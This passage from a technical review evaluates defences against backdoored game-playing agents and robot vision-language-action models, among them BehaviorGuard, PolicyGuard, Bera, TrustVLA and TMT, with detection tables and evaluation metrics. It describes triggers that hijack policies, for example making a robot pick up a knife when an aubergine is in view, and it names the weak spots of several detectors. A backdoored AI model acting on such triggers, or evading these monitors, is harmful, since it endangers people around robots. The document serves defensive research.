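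Both test games satisfied that requirement. In a version of Atari Boxing, the policy reads 32 numbers from the game's memory, and the trigger changed one number that is otherwise always zero. A few dozen clean samples were enough to restore normal performance. In Breakout, the trigger was a small square in a corner of the screen. Each observation is four frames, or 28,224 numbers, and the defence used up to about 37,000 samples and kept about 20,000 directions. It had to keep enough directions to preserve useful information, but few enough to exclude the trigger.

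*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the method to policies that manage mobile networks. Recovery stayed at 100% with only eight clean observations, but the method still assumes that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace.

This assumption looks doubtful for robot cameras. A corner of the Breakout screen never changes, but a robot's camera moves, and lighting and clutter vary, so clean images probably vary at least a little in almost every direction. A red mug would then lie partly inside the safe subspace. The size of the matrix is another obstacle. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, so P would have about 23 billion entries, though a defender could store a compressed form.

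### Triggers that look like normal game states

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) tested the projection against a trigger made from the game's own elements. In Breakout, the trigger was one missing tile in the wall. Missing tiles are normal, but the rules make this gap practically impossible.

The projection left the missing tile visible to the policy and did not restore the policy's performance. Changing the number of directions it kept made little difference. The filter also took several days to run, longer than the agent took to train.

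Vyas and colleagues then looked for signs of such triggers in the policy's activations. They used a different game, in which an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The trigger was a cross made of lava squares. Many of the policy's 256 neurons responded differently to the cross than to the goal, even though the attacker had rewarded the agent equally for reaching either.

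One detector needs only clean data for calibration. It records the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and finds the range that contains nearly all of each neuron's values. During use, it counts activations outside these ranges and flags the episode if there are too many. The best version, with limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, detected 92% of triggered episodes with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

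The test covered one simple game. The reported result is the best from nine sets of limits and 80 alarm thresholds, and a defender without triggered examples couldn't choose among them so well. The detector also judges whole episodes, so the agent might already be in the lava when the alarm comes. But the method needs no extra calls to the policy and doesn't depend on the form of the output, so it is easier to transfer to a robot than entropy-based detection. The activations of a large VLA would vary much more between scenes than those of this small network, so the normal ranges would have to be wider.

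### Monitoring the action probabilities

*BehaviorGuard* monitors the policy's output rather than the observation. It assumes that making a policy reliably choose the attacker's action distorts its action probabilities, with a slight distortion even when the trigger is absent.

The defender runs the game under clean conditions and records the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the probability of each action k. At step t, if the policy gives action k the probability pₜₖ, the drift score is

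Dₜ = ½ Σₖ [(pₜₖ − μₖ) / (σₖ + ε)]²

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To judge a whole run, the method combines the average drift with the share of steps whose drift scores would be rare in clean play. It flags the run if the result is above the 95th percentile for clean runs, so about 5% of clean runs should cause false alarms.

BehaviorGuard can also intervene during a run. If the drift stays above its own 95th-percentile threshold for five steps in a row, the method starts replacing the policy's actions, each with a probability of one half. The replacement is the most common action at the same time step in clean runs.

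This usually restored normal performance in tests on Atari games, two-player contests and cooperative games. The table shows results for four games with the trigger present, including results for the seven defences that the paper uses for comparison. The first three columns show average scores, and a dash means the paper reports no result.

| Defence | Breakout | Space Invaders | Pong | You Shall Not Pass (games won) |
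|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 114.1 | 2.1 | 18.3% |
| Retraining | 309.0 | 752.0 | 3.0 | 27.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | 23.2 | 396.7 | 0.1 | – |
| FeatureRE | 31.0 | 509.5 | 4.9 | – |
| STRIP | 444.6 | 796.2 | 15.6 | – |
| Subspace projection | 220.7 | 428.9 | – | – |
| BIRD | 404.0 | 653.2 | – | 43.6% |
| SHINE | 570.9 | 951.5 | 17.9 | 47.2% |
| BehaviorGuard | 517.8 | 783.2 | 18.2 | 47.8% |

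Without the trigger, the undefended policies scored 445.3, 722.2 and 16.9, and won 48.7% of games.

STRIP did far better than Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE. *BehaviorGuard* attributes this to the poor quality of the triggers the other two recovered. STRIP doesn't need to recover a trigger, because the attacker supplies it. None of the three has a result for the two-player games, where actions are continuous.

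Even without the trigger, the projection cut the Breakout score from 445.3 to 212.2. This conflicts with the results of Bharti and colleagues, possibly because the projection had too little data. In the paper's timing tests, it had ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps, so no more than 20,000 closely related observations. If the main comparison used the same amount, the subspace estimate was probably poor.

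BehaviorGuard adds little running time. A thousand episodes took 16.2 minutes with it, compared with 13.8 for the policy alone and 77 with the projection. It also remained effective against an attack that limits changes to the reward, although the same attack weakened BIRD and SHINE. The paper leaves attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work.

Backdoored policies in Atari games had more widely spread drift scores than clean ones, but in a two-player game their scores were unusually concentrated. BehaviorGuard therefore also tracks how abruptly the distribution of drift changes from step to step. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this raised the detection rate in three two-player games from 45–52% to 88–92%.

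It is unclear how well these results carry over to robots. The drift formula needs a list of actions with a probability for each, and the paper's conclusion leaves continuous-action policies to future work, even though its two-player games have continuous actions. The averages μₖ also do not depend on the situation. Opening the gripper is rare in most tasks, so a correct release could score as highly as a malicious one, while GoBA's redirected movements could all have ordinary probabilities.

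The response to an alarm would be even harder to transfer. The replacement action depends only on the time since the start of the run, not on what the agent sees. That seems to do little harm in Atari games, but a robot arm repeating the usual movement for step 140 could hit something if the objects were in different places. Stopping the arm would usually be safer, except when it is carrying something hot or supporting a load.

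### Modelling normal pairs of observations and actions

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) monitors the observation and the action together. It doesn't require the policy's weights or action probabilities, so it also suits policies with continuous actions.

In PolicyGuard, the defender collects 20,000 clean episodes and trains a Gaussian process on them to predict each episode's final reward. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. PolicyGuard uses only this uncertainty, called the posterior variance, which is low for situations and actions that resemble the clean data and high for unfamiliar ones.

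A simplified case shows how the variance depends on distance. Suppose the model has learned from a single noise-free point, and a new observation and action lie at distance r from it in the model's internal space. The variance is then

1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. It is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1ℓ, 0.63 at ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. The real model summarises its data with up to 600 such points.

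The model takes complete episodes as input, but the defender needs an answer at every step. PolicyGuard therefore makes several versions of the episode so far, each with an ending from a clean episode. It computes the variance at the current step for each version, discards the highest and lowest quarters of the values, and averages the rest. Performance levelled off at about 64 endings.

Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps have a higher expected variance than clean ones, assuming that triggered steps lie further from the clean data. That assumption has to be tested empirically, and the tests covered three Atari games and four two-player games. They used only the first four steps after the trigger, because an agent typically needs at least seven malicious steps to fail in the Atari games and ten in the others. The table shows average ROC-AUC. In the "hard-coded" attacks, a fixed rule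 detects the trigger and switches control to a separate policy designed to fail.

| Method | Atari, learned backdoor | Atari, hard-coded | Two-player, learned backdoor | Two-player, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | – | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | – | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |

STRIP was the best method for detecting learned backdoors in the Atari games but no better than guessing for hard-coded ones. One likely reason is that blending alters the trigger slightly, so an exact rule no longer matches it.

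A detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.86 still raises many false alarms when it judges every step. Against a more recent attack on Pong, PolicyGuard detected 75% of triggered steps with a false-alarm rate of 10%, which would mean about 20 false alarms in a clean episode of 200 steps. Waiting for five alarms in a row, as BehaviorGuard does, would remove most of these if errors at different steps were independent. But under the same assumption, the detector would flag all of a given five triggered steps only about 24% of the time, and the agent may fail after seven triggered steps.

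Guo and Huang also tested adaptive attackers. In two-player games, malicious actions designed to look normal to the detector produced a working backdoor only when the poisoning rate exceeded 40%. Above that rate, the agent played noticeably worse without the trigger, and the detector's uncertainty still rose. In Breakout, the detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.837 against a trigger designed to keep the uncertainty low, after the defender had updated the model.

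PolicyGuard only detects attacks, so Guo and Huang suggest combining it with a safe default action or with a repair step from another method. They acknowledge that all of their tests were in simulation.

Collecting the clean data for a VLA would take a lot of work. At six actions a second, OpenVLA would need nearly eight days on one graphics card to produce 20,000 episodes of 200 steps, and a real robot would also need someone to reset the scene between episodes. Because PolicyGuard checks the observation as well as the action, it has a better chance than BehaviorGuard of detecting GoBA's box. But a harmless box or a new tablecloth could raise the same alarm if it never appeared in the clean episodes. In the paper's noise test, detection became much worse once random disturbances to the observation passed a moderate size.

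## Run-time detectors built for vision-language-action models

Most of the screens described so far were developed for classifiers or game-playing agents, but three detectors from 2026 were designed for VLAs. They use the model's internal activations, so they can also be applied to models that output no probabilities.

A VLA divides each camera image into small square patches and represents each patch as a vector, called an image token. OpenVLA uses a grid of 16 by 16 patches, or 256 tokens. In the network's layers, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens, using weights that set how much each token contributes to the others. A defender who can read the tokens and the attention weights can look for the part of the image that is causing the robot's behaviour.

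### Bera: erasing suspicious patches

*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the early layers of a backdoored model attend to clean and triggered images similarly. In the later layers, attention shifts from the objects the robot should handle to the trigger. The paper's defence, Bera, uses this shift to locate the trigger and removes it from the image before the policy acts.

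The defender takes the image tokens from about a fifth of the successful clean rollouts and computes their mean μ and covariance Σ. Each token bⱼ of a new image then gets the score

sⱼ = (bⱼ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (bⱼ − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the token lies from the average relative to the natural spread in each direction. SPECTRE's whitening uses the same idea. Bera flags a token if its score is above a threshold that only a small share of clean tokens should exceed. If that share were 1%, two or three of the 256 tokens in a clean image would be flagged by chance, so Bera also uses attention.

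For each layer from the middle of the network onwards, Bera averages the attention that each image token receives, sorts the tokens into six groups by this average, and keeps the group with the highest attention. Six is also the number of joints in the robot arm, though it's unclear why the joints should matter. Bera treats a token as part of the trigger only if it has an unusual score and belongs to the high-attention group in at least one layer.

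An object that is not a trigger could meet both conditions. Every image has a group with the highest attention, and that group will often include the object the robot is meant to pick up. If this object never appeared in the clean reference data, Bera might erase it.

To remove the trigger, Bera hides the suspicious patches and passes the image to a masked autoencoder, a separate network trained to fill in hidden patches from their surroundings. The policy then acts on the reconstructed image.

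Li and colleagues tested Bera on real robots with OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, a VLA for grasping with robot hands. The trigger was a checkerboard covering a tenth of the camera's view, and the target was a dangerous movement, such as hitting the table. Attack success rate here is the share of triggered trials in which the robot made that movement. Each figure comes from 30 trials.

| Task | Attack success on OpenVLA, before and after | Attack success on DexGraspVLA, before and after | Task completed despite the trigger, DexGraspVLA with Bera |
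|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping a can | 96.7% → 6.7% | 96.7% → 3.3% | 83.3% |
| Lifting a cube | 93.3% → 3.3% | 90.0% → 10.0% | 70.0% |
| Pulling out a tissue | 93.3% → 3.3% | 93.3% → 13.3% | 66.7% |
| Shaking hands | 90.0% → 6.7% | 93.3% → 6.7% | 76.7% |

When the trigger was absent, Bera reduced the number of successful trials by at most one in 30. When the trigger was present, DexGraspVLA with Bera completed its task in 74.2% of trials on average and made the attacker's movement in 8.3%. The other 17.5% were presumably other kinds of failure, and most of these may be unrelated to the trigger, since the policy with Bera also failed in 14.2% of trials without it. The next best of the six defences in the comparison was DeDe, which masks patches at random before reconstructing the image. With DeDe, the policy completed its task in only 34.2% of trials with the trigger.

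Li and colleagues scored Bera by averaging the success rate without the trigger and the share of triggered trials in which the attack failed. The full method scored 87.5%. The score fell most, to 57.5%, when they replaced the Mahalanobis test with a random choice of patches. It fell to 68.3% when they blanked the patches instead of reconstructing them, and to 78.8% when they removed the attention filter.

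Bera performed worse against a red bottle cap, which fits naturally into the scene, than against the checkerboard. Each demonstration paired a single image, taken before the robot moved, with the whole movement that followed. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well Bera handles a trigger that comes into view halfway through a task.

### TrustVLA: testing a region before erasing it

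Fu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Bera, add a check in TrustVLA that Bera lacks. Before erasing a region, TrustVLA temporarily hides it and tests whether the model's internal state returns to normal.

This requires a measure of what is normal. A language model ends with a layer that turns a token's activations into one score for each of the V entries in its vocabulary. TrustVLA applies that layer to the tokens at every depth of the network, not only at the end. If h is a token's activation vector and wₖ holds the weights for vocabulary entry k, the token's total evidence E and its uncertainty U are

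E = Σₖ exp(wₖ · h), U = V / (E + 2V)

Uncertainty varies between patches on clean images but becomes low and nearly uniform when the trigger is present. Fu and colleagues suggest that the trigger pushes many tokens in the same direction, which multiplies their evidence by a common factor. Suppose two patches have evidence V and 3V, with uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.20. If the trigger multiplies both amounts of evidence by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.03, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05.

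TrustVLA's overall score R adds up five statistics, each standardised on clean rollouts. Two measure how low the average and minimum uncertainty are. Two more measure how high the evidence is at its peak and in the late layers, and the last measures how much uncertainty varies across the image at the first layer. None of the five measures uniformity in the late layers directly, so the score responds mainly to the amount of evidence and to disturbance at the first layer. TrustVLA flags an observation if R is above

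τ = Q + λ · MAD

where Q is a high percentile of the clean scores, MAD is their median absolute deviation, and λ sets the safety margin.

After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for image tokens that receive much more attention in the late layers than across the network as a whole. It combines these into candidate regions of at most 16 tokens, about 6% of the image, and hides each region S in turn. It accepts S only if

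R(image with S hidden) ≤ τ

If several regions pass, it picks one that lowers the score a lot relative to its size and fills it in from the surrounding image. If none passes, a fail-safe should stop the robot.

The check helps because a conspicuous region may not be the trigger. In one set of BadVLA tests, the robot completed 74.0% of triggered rollouts when TrustVLA chose regions by attention alone, and 88.4% when it used the full search.

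### TrustVLA's results on its own test attacks

Fu and colleagues tested the detector TrustVLA on OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator, using 2,000 triggered and 2,000 clean rollouts for each of two attacks, BadVLA and INFUSE. TrustVLA flagged 1,989 of the triggered BadVLA rollouts (99.5%) and all of the triggered INFUSE ones, with no false alarms. It also raised no alarm in 40 rollouts where the researchers added a harmless white or grey patch to the image.

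With the defence, attack success averaged 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE, compared with 100% for both without a defence. Success was measured the same way as in their test of weight resets. Compressing the images or adding random noise to them left attack success at 100%.

Most of the remaining failures under BadVLA seem to come from erasing the wrong region. Average task success rose from 90.2% to 96.1% when the system was given the trigger's location. In a smaller test on LIBERO's long tasks, five of 50 triggered rollouts failed, all in two cluttered tasks where the robot had to place objects in or next to others.

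Recovery was weaker on π0.5, the flow-matching model. The remaining attack success rate was 0.4% on the spatial tasks but 24.1% on the long ones. The researchers also tested a π0.5 policy on a real robot arm, with a purple wooden block as the trigger. The table shows how many of 30 runs succeeded.

| Condition | Strawberries into a bowl | Stacking blocks on a plate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean policy, no trigger | 26 | 30 |
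| BadVLA policy, no trigger | 17 | 28 |
| BadVLA policy, trigger present | 1 | 1 |
| BadVLA policy, trigger present, TrustVLA on | 15 | 24 |

TrustVLA restored most of the performance lost to the trigger. On the strawberry task, the difference between 15 and 17 successes could easily be due to chance. But even without the trigger, the backdoored policy was much worse at that task than the clean one, which no image filter can fix.

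On clean inputs, TrustVLA's monitoring added a modest 6 to 21 milliseconds to a policy call that took a little over 100. In triggered rollouts, it searched for a region in only 3% to 8% of calls, but this raised the average added time to between 16 and 50 milliseconds. These figures imply that each search takes roughly 0.4 seconds. The robot would have to wait for the search to finish, which may be acceptable when placing a bowl but not when catching a slipping object.

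### Triggers that nobody can cut out of the image

Both Bera and TrustVLA assume a compact trigger that is visible in the image. There is no patch to erase when the trigger is a phrase in the instruction, a colour filter over the whole image, or the arm pose that *State Backdoor* uses. Fu and colleagues say that TrustVLA should halt the robot in such cases, but it can do so only if the score detects the trigger.

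Erasing a physical object from the image risks a collision, as self-distillation does. If TrustVLA erased GoBA's box, the policy might drive the arm into it.

### TMT: learning normal tokens and normal processing

The detector in *TMT* only raises an alarm and doesn't look for a region to erase, so in principle it can respond to triggers of any form that change the model's activations. *TMT* trains two networks on clean rollouts of the suspect policy and leaves the policy unchanged.

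One network learns what the tokens normally look like as they enter the main stack of layers. It uses flow matching, the technique that π0 uses to generate actions. Training mixes the tokens X with random noise ε in varying proportions t,

Z = (1 − t)X + tε

and the network f learns to predict ε − X from the mixture. It also receives c, the average of the tokens from the previous policy call, which tells it what the robot has just seen.

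During use, the defender adds no noise, so t = 0. The noise averages zero and the network has no way to predict it, so the best possible output is −X. The score measures how far the network is from that answer:

s = ‖X + f(X, 0; c)‖² / (Nd)

where N is the number of tokens and d is the length of each. A high score means that the tokens don't resemble the clean ones. Computing it takes about three milliseconds.

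The second network learns how each layer normally changes the tokens. If H_ℓ holds the tokens at depth ℓ, the change is

Δ_ℓ = (H_(ℓ+1) − H_ℓ) / σ_ℓ

where σ_ℓ puts different layers on the same scale. The network predicts Δ_ℓ from H_ℓ, and the score is the average error over the tokens it predicts worst. This could work better than the token score on a new task. Unfamiliar objects produce unfamiliar tokens, but a clean input may still pass through the layers in a familiar way.

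TMT monitors only one of these changes between layers, which it selects after a suspected attack. If the token score flags a rollout of a familiar task and the prediction errors in that rollout are also abnormal, TMT treats the rollout as a confirmed incident, even though no person has to check what happened. It then selects the change with the largest standardised error. From then on, either score can raise an alarm.

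### Ten other detectors on unfamiliar tasks

A robot that follows written instructions will encounter tasks that its detector was not trained on. *TMT* tests how detectors handle such tasks, using backdoored OpenVLA-OFT policies on LIBERO's ten long tasks. It trains each detector on clean rollouts of three tasks and tests it on the others.

The comparison includes STRIP and TeCo, adapted to measure how the policy's actions respond when the image is altered. It uses TrustVLA only as a detector, without its image repair. DUP-MS was designed for language models, and the five methods below TrustVLA in the table detect general anomalies or robot failures. Each cell gives the detection rate, followed by the false-alarm rate. A single alarm at any point flags the rollout.

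| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 22.6% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 0.8% / 2.0% |
| TeCo | 0.6% / 7.7% | 5.7% / 0.9% | 6.0% / 1.6% |
| DeDe | 0.6% / 3.4% | 2.0% / 6.9% | 0% / 0% |
| DUP-MS | 0% / 0.3% | 4.9% / 0% | 1.6% / 2.0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| Deep SVDD | 0% / 43.7% | 42.9% / 42.9% | 20.0% / 16.8% |
| RND | 1.4% / 8.6% | 0.6% / 37.4% | 16.8% / 30.4% |
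| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 22.8% / 0% |
| LogpZO | 0% / 2.9% | 0.3% / 41.4% | 10.0% / 40.0% |
| FIPER | 0% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 1.1% | 26.0% / 0% |
| TMT | 100% / 0.57% | 83.4% / 8.57% | 73.6% / 0% |

BadVLA appears to be the easiest attack to detect from activations, because its training pushes the model's representations of triggered images away from those of clean ones. TrustVLA detected every BadVLA rollout, even on unfamiliar tasks, which independently supports Fu and colleagues' result.

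On GoBA, TrustVLA flagged clean rollouts more often than triggered ones. Unfamiliar tasks explain only part of this. When the researchers gave every detector clean rollouts from all the tasks, TrustVLA's false-alarm rate on GoBA fell to 22.2%, but it still detected only 18.6% of triggered rollouts. On DropVLA, it detected 10.0% of triggered rollouts, with a false-alarm rate of 21.9%.

The kind of attack is a more likely reason. BadVLA and INFUSE, on which Fu and colleagues developed the score, only have to make the robot fail. Under GoBA, the policy still has to find a box, grasp it and carry it, which requires a detailed internal representation of the scene, so the loss of detail that TrustVLA looks for may never happen. The choice of model could also matter because OpenVLA-OFT, unlike the original OpenVLA, doesn't use the vocabulary layer to produce its actions. But TrustVLA succeeds against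 BadVLA on the same model, which suggests that this isn't the main problem.

Deep SVDD has the second-highest detection rate on GoBA, 42.86%, but its false-alarm rate is the same. That figure is three sevenths, and there were seven test tasks, so the detector probably flagged every rollout of three tasks and none of the other four. If so, it was detecting unfamiliar tasks rather than attacks.

### When a threshold doesn't transfer

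The table below shows how much some of these detectors depend on familiar tasks. It uses the GoBA results and adds ROC-AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks triggered rollouts above clean ones, regardless of the threshold.

| Detector | Unfamiliar tasks: ROC-AUC | Detection / false alarms | All tasks familiar: ROC-AUC | Detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.940 | 4.0% / 0% | 0.949 | 80.4% / 3.0% |
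| DeDe | 0.631 | 2.0% / 6.9% | 0.906 | 66.8% / 5.0% |
| RND | 0.189 | 0.6% / 37.4% | 0.972 | 85.8% / 3.4% |
| FIPER | 0.297 | 5.1% / 1.1% | 0.976 | 69.6% / 3.8% |
| TrustVLA | 0.268 | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.325 | 18.6% / 22.2% |
| TMT | 0.983 | 83.4% / 8.57% | 0.996 | 95.4% / 0.6% |

STRIP ranked the rollouts almost equally well in both settings, but its detection rate rose from 4% to 80%. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a detector's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group of rollouts. On the familiar tasks, clean rollouts average 7.6, so a threshold of 9.9 gives about 1% false alarms. On the new tasks, clean rollouts average 6.0 and triggered ones 8.2. A triggered rollout then scores higher than a clean one 94% of the time, but only about 4% of triggered rollouts exceed that threshold.

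Scores can easily shift between tasks. A rollout's score comes from its most suspicious moment, and a longer task has more moments that could look suspicious. STRIP's score also depends on how much the actions normally change when the image does, which will differ between pushing a drawer shut and placing a mug.

If the defender in the example collected clean rollouts of the new tasks and reset the threshold to give 1% false alarms, the threshold would fall to about 8.3 and detection would rise to about 45%. A ROC-AUC of 0.94 therefore doesn't guarantee good detection at a low false-alarm rate, even with a suitable threshold.

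A new threshold wouldn't help RND. Its ROC-AUC fell from 0.972 to 0.189, so clean rollouts of the new tasks usually scored as more suspicious than triggered ones. RND was trained only on the robot's physical state, such as the position of its arm, and a new task takes the arm to new positions with or without an attack. It would have to be trained on rollouts of the new task, as it was in the all-familiar setting.

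*ATAAT* (2026), which mainly proposes an attack on VLAs, also adapted STRIP and activation clustering to robot policies. Both methods had high false-alarm rates because clean behaviour varied so much between tasks. In *TMT*, by contrast, STRIP had few false alarms but missed most attacks on unfamiliar tasks. A threshold that doesn't fit the task may explain both results, since it can be either too low or too high.

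A defender who knows the robot's next task could gain a lot by recording some clean rollouts of it first. A test by Fu and colleagues on stored TrustVLA scores gives an idea of how many might be needed. Setting the threshold from five clean samples gave a false-alarm rate of 17.2%, while using 40 reduced it to 2.5%. Recording rollouts in advance wouldn't help a household robot that has to act on a new instruction immediately.

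### What TMT's lead depends on

The second network provides nearly all of TMT's advantage on unfamiliar tasks. The table shows the detection rates for each score used alone.

| Score | GoBA, familiar tasks | GoBA, unfamiliar tasks | DropVLA, familiar tasks | DropVLA, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | 95.4% | 0.6% | 100% | 15.2% |
| Changes between layers only | 88.8% | 83.4% | 72.0% | 73.6% |

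The layer score also can't be used until TMT has caught an attack on a familiar task. Until then, a defender would have only the token score, which misses almost every GoBA rollout on a new task, so TMT could easily miss a trigger that first appears during an unfamiliar task. As far as the paper describes them, the other ten detectors had no comparable chance to adjust to an attack before the test.

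TMT detects some attacks faster than others. On unfamiliar tasks, it usually flagged GoBA at the first policy call after the trigger appeared, but took an average of 5.7 calls to flag DropVLA. OpenVLA-OFT outputs eight actions per call, so the alarm would come about 45 actions after the trigger, when the robot has probably already opened its gripper.

*TMT* also reports GoBA results on unfamiliar tasks for two other models, where its lead over the best alternative was smaller. On π0.5, it detected 87.7% of triggered rollouts with no false alarms, while FIPER detected 86.7% with 8.0% false alarms. On VLA-Adapter, a small VLA, it detected 83.3%, compared with 79.7% for ReDiffuser. The closest alternative differed between the models, so a defender couldn't assume that the runner-up in one test would work elsewhere.

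The researchers also tested a real robot arm running π0.5. When an aubergine was in view, the GoBA backdoor made the robot pick up a knife instead of the object in its instruction. Each detector was trained on two tasks and tested on two others, with 30 rollouts per task. TMT and RND both detected every attack and raised no false alarms, while TrustVLA detected none. RND had failed badly against the same attack in simulation, so the real tasks may have been too simple to show which detectors are reliable. The researchers left out STRIP and TeCo because their repeated policy calls were too slow for the robot.

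*TMT* describes its comparison as post hoc, which usually means the researchers settled on the analysis after running the experiments. They also adapted all ten competing methods themselves, and someone who knew STRIP or TrustVLA better might have got better results from them. No other group appears to have tested TMT yet, so its detection rates on unfamiliar tasks are best treated as provisional.

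### Related tests by other groups

Bera and TrustVLA both try to find the trigger in the image and remove it, an approach that has some support from outside their research group. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* tests a similar filter on factory robot arms, using a policy that takes images but no written instructions. The filter uses clean demonstrations to identify the parts of the image that show objects needed for the task, and leaves those alone. It then uses the policy's attention to find suspicious regions elsewhere and removes them.

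With the trigger present and the filter on, the robot completed a sorting task in all five runs, although the attacker's behaviour still appeared in one of them. With fine-tuning on clean data instead of the filter, it completed none of five runs. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of only about 50%, so this evidence is encouraging but weak. On a small onboard computer, the filter slowed the robot only slightly, from 32 sorting cycles in ten minutes to 29.

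Protecting the task objects makes the filter less likely to erase something the robot needs, but gives an attacker an obvious place to put the trigger. The researchers acknowledge that a trigger on a task object or on the arm could bypass the filter. They suggest using depth measurements to find such triggers, and note that the arm would often hide them as it moved, making the attack less reliable.

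*TabVLA*, the earlier version of the DropVLA paper, explores a detector meant to reconstruct the visual trigger from the stream of incoming images. As with trigger inversion, reconstruction should be easier for DropVLA's red dot than for a physical object.

All of these methods except perhaps the last need access to the model's internals, which customers of a cloud service may not have. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) adds that internal features may not keep the same meaning over time or transfer between models. It also questions whether a shift in those features reliably predicts unsafe behaviour. In *TMT*'s tests of TrustVLA on GoBA, it did not.

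## Judging whether a defence works

TrustVLA detected almost every attack in its own paper but fewer than a fifth of the GoBA rollouts in a later comparison. To spot such gaps before deployment, an evaluator needs to know what harm a defence does when there is no attack and how often attacks still succeed against it. They also need results from tests with other attacks, unfamiliar tasks and an attacker who knows the defence.

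### Clean performance

A defence can stop every attack by making the model useless. In the AttackVLA benchmark, Li and colleagues added a sentence to the robot's instructions that was meant to restrict it to normal tasks. The success rate of a targeted backdoor on OpenVLA fell from 75.4% to zero, but the model's success rate on clean inputs also fell to zero.

Combined scores can hide this kind of damage. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences for image classifiers, use a defence effectiveness rate:

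DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

where a rise in either quantity counts as a fall of zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Suppose another defence cuts attack success from 100% to zero but also cuts clean accuracy from 93% to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. It scores (1 − 0.83 + 1)/2, or 0.585, which ranks it above leaving the model alone.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, used a stricter score called fidelity in its TrojAI programme. Fidelity is the fraction of attack success that a repair removes, multiplied by the fraction of clean accuracy that the repair keeps. The destructive defence above would score 0.11, and doing nothing would score zero.

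Even fidelity needs a baseline when the test includes clean models. The best entry scored 0.52 on a leaderboard for repairing language models in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Clean models automatically get full marks for the first factor, and the leaderboard's averages imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean. An entry that changed nothing would therefore have scored about 0.43.

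An evaluator should ask for separate figures for clean performance and attack success, each measured before and after the defence. For a policy, clean performance means task success over many rollouts without the trigger.

### Attack success without labels

For a classifier, a low attack success rate shows only that triggered inputs rarely receive the target label. *BackdoorBench* therefore also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the network classifies correctly. The two figures can add up to less than 100%, because a repaired network may give a label that is neither the target nor the correct one.

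Wu and colleagues found that this shortfall grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 with ten to Tiny ImageNet with 200. They conclude that the correct answer is harder to recover when there are more candidates. Ordinary mistakes explain part of the trend, since a clean network scored only 57.8% on Tiny ImageNet. But they can't explain why the shortfall was larger for the 43 classes of traffic signs than for CIFAR-10, because clean networks classify traffic signs more accurately. Continuous actions have no finite list of candidates, so checking that a policy returns to correct behaviour is especially important.

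As in their repair tests, Fu and colleagues measure the attack success that remains under TrustVLA as the share of the policy's normal task success that the trigger takes away. On LIBERO's long tasks, the backdoored π0.5 policy succeeded 79.8% of the time without the trigger, and 60.6% of the time with the trigger present and the defence on. The remaining attack success rate is therefore (79.8 − 60.6)/79.8, or 24.1%.

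The result depends on the baseline. The 79.8% comes from the undefended policy, whereas the paper's OpenVLA results use the defended policy's success without the trigger. If a defence lowered success without the trigger to 70%, the second baseline would give (70 − 60.6)/70, or 13.4%, even though the robot completed no more tasks under attack. Compared with a policy that had never had a backdoor, which succeeded 88.4% of the time on the same tasks, the user has lost 31.4% of the task success.

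Lost task success also misses a policy that completes its task while doing something else. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of rollouts without the trigger, and 100 triggered rollouts with a defence on turn out like this:

| What the robot did | Rollouts |
|---|---|
| Completed the user's task only | 70 |
| Completed the user's task and performed the attacker's action | 15 |
| Performed the attacker's action only | 5 |
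| Neither | 10 |

The robot completed the user's task in 85 rollouts, so the lost task success is (90 − 85)/90, or 5.6%. The attacker's action happened in 20% of rollouts. If that action is swinging the arm close to a person, the 20% matters far more than the 5.6%.

The repair results in *TMT* have this limitation because they show how often the robot completed the user's task after self-distillation, but not how often it also picked up GoBA's box.

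A target-specific measure counts how often the model carries out the attacker's action, without counting ordinary failures as attacks. With one backdoor from AttackVLA, the model SpatialVLA completed 19% of the long tasks when the trigger was absent. If attack success were measured as one minus task success, it would be 81% even without the trigger. With the trigger, the robot carried out the attacker's action sequence in 21% of trials.

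A target-specific measure can be too strict. Li and colleagues count a success only if the robot reproduces the whole predefined sequence, so a robot that grabs the wrong object and then drops it would not count. A defence might also make an attack less precise without stopping it from ruining the task. An evaluator therefore needs both kinds of measure, plus a count of partial successes. It also helps to show the trigger to a clean policy and record how often it performs the same action, because clean robots sometimes drop things too.

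### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In *TMT*'s comparison with only familiar tasks, the language-model detector DUP-MS flagged 99.2% of GoBA rollouts, but it also flagged 62.8% of clean ones.

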